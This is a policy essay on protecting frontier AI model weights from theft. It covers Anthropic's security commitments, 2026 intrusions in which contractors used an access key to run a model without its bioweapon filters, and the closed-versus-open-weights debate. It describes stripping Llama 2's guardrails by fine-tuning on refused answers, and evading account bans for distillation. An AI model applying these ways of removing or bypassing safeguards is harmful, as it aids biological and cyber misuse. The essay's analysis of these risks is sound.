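In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. RAND had made that judgement nearly two years earlier, in 2024. It is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise SL4. Anthropic used the quotation only to illustrate how hard the higher levels would be to meet. It argued more broadly that one company might be unable to meet them alone. It also said it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. This explanation is more candid than quietly weakening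 the requirements would have been, but the new commitment is still weaker.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless competitors.

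Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this division. It requires Anthropic to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas Anthropic previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic said that some of the information was sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation as the company grew.

### Current goals for stopping states

Anthropic's only remaining promise is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also publishes goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the policy describes them as targets, not "hard commitments". Even for the existing protections, Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

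As of October 2026, Anthropic's main security goal was to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It had just added the physical security of data centres to the list, because it was building more of its own. It also aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. These dates look late, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which is when it recommends that the industry have SL4 security.

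The more ambitious work is in two "moonshot" projects. For one, Anthropic built small prototypes of how it would operate under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. It had announced the project in April 2026 with a first deadline of 15 May, but ten days beforehand it postponed the deadline to 30 September to concentrate on the general improvements. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

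By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It reported that it had broadly achieved the project's aims and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had not focused on the matching physical security. The isolation matters because RAND's SL5 calls for keeping weights offline when customers aren't using them. The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This protects customers from secretly altered models but doesn't protect the weights from theft.

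### The intrusions of 2026

Two known intrusions in 2026 did not reach the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one of them, drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in August. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take weights, obtain customer data or break into the company's core networks.

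In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems, again with no report of exposed weights.

These cases are weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards the weights, because neither is known to have tested those defences. The contractor case is still worrying, because limits on outgoing data only help if somebody notices the theft under way, and Anthropic learned of this case only from an outsider. The Next Web also reports that a setting on the same contractor platforms had switched off the biological filters and the logging for eleven months. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it reviewed the conversations, but concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

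### What Anthropic asks of governments

In 2023 Anthropic mainly asked for cooperation and purchasing rules, and raised legal mandates as a later possibility. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked for legal duties for developers that train models above a certain computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

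Anthropic proposed that the theft of a covered model's weights should count as a "Critical Safety Incident", alongside events such as a loss of control that injures someone. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 15 days of discovering the theft or having good reason to believe it had happened, and could face civil penalties for failing to do so. A theft that left no trace would therefore not have to be reported. The public might not learn of reported thefts, because Anthropic wants the reports exempt from public records laws.

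Developers would also have to run a security programme "robust to external and insider threats", test it regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. Anthropic named sophisticated state actors among the likely thieves, but did not propose a minimum level such as SL4. Its own ASL-3 standard excludes employees with access to the weights, but the proposal does not, so the law could require more protection against insiders than ASL-3 does. Anthropic also suggested trials of security tests run by government agencies or jointly with them, which would give outsiders a chance to check how well the defences work.

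## Does keeping a model closed matter if a state can steal it?

Amodei conceded in 2023 that a determined state could steal Claude's weights. If so, it isn't obvious what Anthropic gains by not publishing them. Closed release is partly meant to keep dangerous abilities away from adversaries. But a thief can do anything with stolen weights that people can do with published ones, so closed release keeps a model from an adversary only while the developer's security holds.

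No Anthropic leader appears to have said outright that a closed model is effectively published if a state can steal it. That is an inference, mainly from Amodei's Senate testimony, where he treated theft and uncontrolled release as two forms of the same "export". He came closest in February 2025, when Schneider asked when governments would get nervous about open models. Amodei said that if a model was very powerful, "I don't want it given to the Chinese by being stolen", and he didn't want it given to them by being released either. He called the security difference between open and closed models "for some intents and purposes, overblown", because the power of the model mattered most.

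Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team and now runs Palisade Research, told Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (April 2024) that his team had removed the guardrails from Llama 2, a model Meta had published, for no more than a couple of hundred dollars. They did this by training it on examples of the answers it had learned to refuse. The same method would work on stolen weights. Ladish also compared weights with the plans for the F-35 fighter jet, which he said China had stolen. The plans were useful, but nobody could print an aircraft from them, whereas a thief can run a stolen model.

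### Closure against a state and against a terrorist group

How much closed release achieves depends on who wants the weights. If a developer publishes them, every actor has them for certain. If it doesn't, an actor has them only if it can steal them or get them from someone who did. The benefit of closure against a given actor is therefore roughly:

harm the actor could do with the weights × chance that it fails to obtain them

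The percentages in this table are invented, and only show how the formula works.

| Actor | Chance of obtaining the weights | Share of the harm that closure prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Determined state | 90% | 10% |
| Small terrorist group, stealing for itself | 2% | 98% |
| The same group, if a state that has the file passes it on 5% of the time | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| The same group, if the state passes it on 50% of the time | 46.1% | 53.9% |

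By this measure, keeping the model closed does almost nothing to prevent harm from the state, but it prevents almost all the harm from the terrorist group, even though the state probably has the weights. If the state has a 90% chance of stealing the weights and a 5% chance of then passing them on, the group has a 4.5% chance of getting them through the state. The group's own attempts raise its total chance to about 6.4%.

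The value of keeping a model closed therefore depends heavily on whether states share what they steal. They may have reasons to be careful. Amodei has argued that preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too, and a state that gave terrorists a dangerous model could become their target. But someone else could steal the model from that state, and some states are more reckless than China.

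The percentages can mislead in two ways. First, each is a share of the harm that one attacker could do, and a state could do far more harm than a small group. If the state could do a hundred times as much, stopping 10% of its harm would prevent about ten times as much harm as stopping 98% of the group's. Second, there are many small groups. If 50 of them each had an independent 2% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%, and that group could then post the weights online.

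Even so, the comparison shows why it can make sense for Anthropic's ASL-3 standard to cover terrorists and most criminals but not states that target the company. A developer that can't stop such a state from stealing its model can still have a good reason not to publish the weights, which is to keep them from those other groups.

### How long closure lasts

The formula leaves out time. An adversary that can't steal a model may build or download one as good a few months later.

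Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimated an American lead of "at least several months". Distillation helps keep the gap small without theft of weights. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of the frontier, though not level with it.

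This matters most for the terrorist group. Chinese laboratories often publish their weights, so a group with no hope of stealing Claude might only have to wait about seven months for an equally capable open model. Keeping Claude closed would then delay the harm more than prevent it. In May, Anthropic noted that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, which could lengthen the delay. But in July the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost.

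A few months help defenders more in some fields than in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to selected partners only. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Seven months is enough time to patch a browser, but protecting a population against a new pandemic would take longer. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

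The same lag limits how much a state gains from theft. A country seven months behind gains about seven months by stealing the newest model, unless it can use that model to speed up its own research.

### Control over ordinary users

Even if a state has a copy of the model, the developer can still monitor and restrict everyone else's use of it. As The Decoder points out, developers already know from their usage data that people try to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Nobody collects such data when people run a model on their own machines.

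Amodei told Schneider that this control would even allow trade with China. An American company could rent a model to Chinese users for drug development or cleaner energy, he said, and block questions about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. Chhabra told the Senate, however, that since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China, a policy that also requires a closed model.

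The distillation campaigns show how easily users can get around this control. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Amodei has acknowledged that a company often can't identify such accounts until they have taken a great deal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

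The power to withdraw a model is more dependable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. No order could have recalled an open-weight model or a stolen copy of Fable. But customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access overnight, which is a good argument for having a model that nobody else can switch off.

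### The case for much stronger security

Some people accept that states can steal the weights and conclude that developers need far better protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that America's spending on AI would be wasted if China could steal the result. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He worried more about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately put it to work on a successor. That theft would gain the thief much more than a few months.

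Aschenbrenner cited a security expert's estimate that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort to protect them. Cutting the chance of theft to below 10% would more or less require a government project. In the invented example, cutting it that far would raise the share of harm prevented by keeping the model closed from 10% to more than 90%. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency.

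Aschenbrenner accepted that tight security would slow research. He argued that a company would lose ground to its rivals if it alone took a 10% slowdown, but that the country would be better off if every company did. Anthropic made a similar point in 2026, when it said it might be unable to meet the higher security levels alone. Aschenbrenner also wanted equally tight security for the machines that run models for customers, which is hard to reconcile with selling the public access to those models over the internet.

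Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, argued for more of it in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He proposed leaving low-risk models unregulated and treating the riskiest as state secrets, with government-audited data centres and vetted staff. He criticised Amodei for proposing transparency rules, arguing that publishing safety tests does nothing to stop spies. That is true, but Amodei had separately asked for government help against espionage a few months earlier.

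In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Harjas (2026) goes further and argues that America shouldn't let its laboratories push the frontier at all until they can withstand state hackers. If the purpose of racing is to stay ahead of China, building a model that China can steal defeats that purpose. Harjas cites recent break-ins by security startups, including one that took over two employee accounts at OpenAI. These show that company networks are weak, but are less informative about the separate defences around the weights. The argument also assumes that China wouldn't catch up during the wait, though with a gap of about seven months it might.

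### The case for open weights

Others conclude that if closed models aren't safe, there is less reason to object to open ones. On 24 July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban Chinese models, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who included Microsoft and Meta, wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let many more people find flaws and build safeguards. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

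Closed models can be breached, but open models are still riskier. Publication gives the weights to everyone, including groups that would almost certainly have failed to steal them, whereas a breach gives them to whoever carried it out. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Their argument about defence is harder to answer. If a state has stolen a closed model, it can use it to look for flaws in other people's software, while most of those people have no access to anything as good. Keeping the model closed would then have hindered the defenders without stopping the attacker. The developer who blogs as antirez says something like this is already happening, because volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all their bugs unless they get into a company's special access programme. Programmes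 like the one for Mythos Preview help only the people the company picks. But antirez doesn't think openness will always be the answer. He writes that once models are dangerous enough, the security that matters is inside the laboratories, under strong common rules.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has gone back and forth on releasing open models. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI became more powerful (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, according to Reuters, he released a small open-weight model, promised bigger ones, and rejected the idea that concentrating AI in a few hands is the only safe path.

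### Who gains from keeping models closed

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its critics suspect its motives. In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). After Anthropic declined to sign the July 2026 letter, White House AI adviser David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Li Yang made a similar charge in the title of a China Daily column, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026).

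Anthropic has a conflict of interest. As Amodei acknowledges, the company would face less competition if fear of foreign misuse led Washington to restrict open models. But the companies that signed the letter have interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models. Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed later.

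These accusations are about open weights. They apply less well to Anthropic's warnings about theft, because its opponents can use those warnings to argue for open release.

### Amodei's reply of July 2026

Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

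His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services, in which case it would be irrelevant whether anyone published the weights. His second concern was misuse by others, such as cyber or biological attacks. He thought open weights could carry more risk of this kind, because it is very hard to add guardrails or monitor use, and because weights "cannot be withdrawn" after release.

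This ranking weakens the case for keeping models closed more than Amodei acknowledges. Keeping Claude closed does nothing to stop China from training its own model, unless China needs Claude to train it. It mainly helps with his secondary concern, where it works best against the small groups that can't steal the weights.

He proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not include protecting weights from theft.

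In a policy essay the month before, Amodei had called for strong security standards to protect weights, so the omission doesn't show that he had stopped caring about theft. He was replying to a dispute about open models. The omission also fits his main fear, that China will overtake the United States, because a stolen copy of an American model would by itself only let China catch up.

But the three measures depend on security that he doesn't mention. Chip controls limit how many copies of a stolen model a state can run, but they don't prevent the theft. Stopping distillation achieves less if the same laboratory can get the original model. If a test shows that a closed model is too dangerous to release, the developer can hold it back, but someone could still steal the file from its servers.

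The subject was again missing from his headline proposals in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A slower pace would make theft more damaging, because a thief would have more time to catch up with the current model before the developer built the next one.
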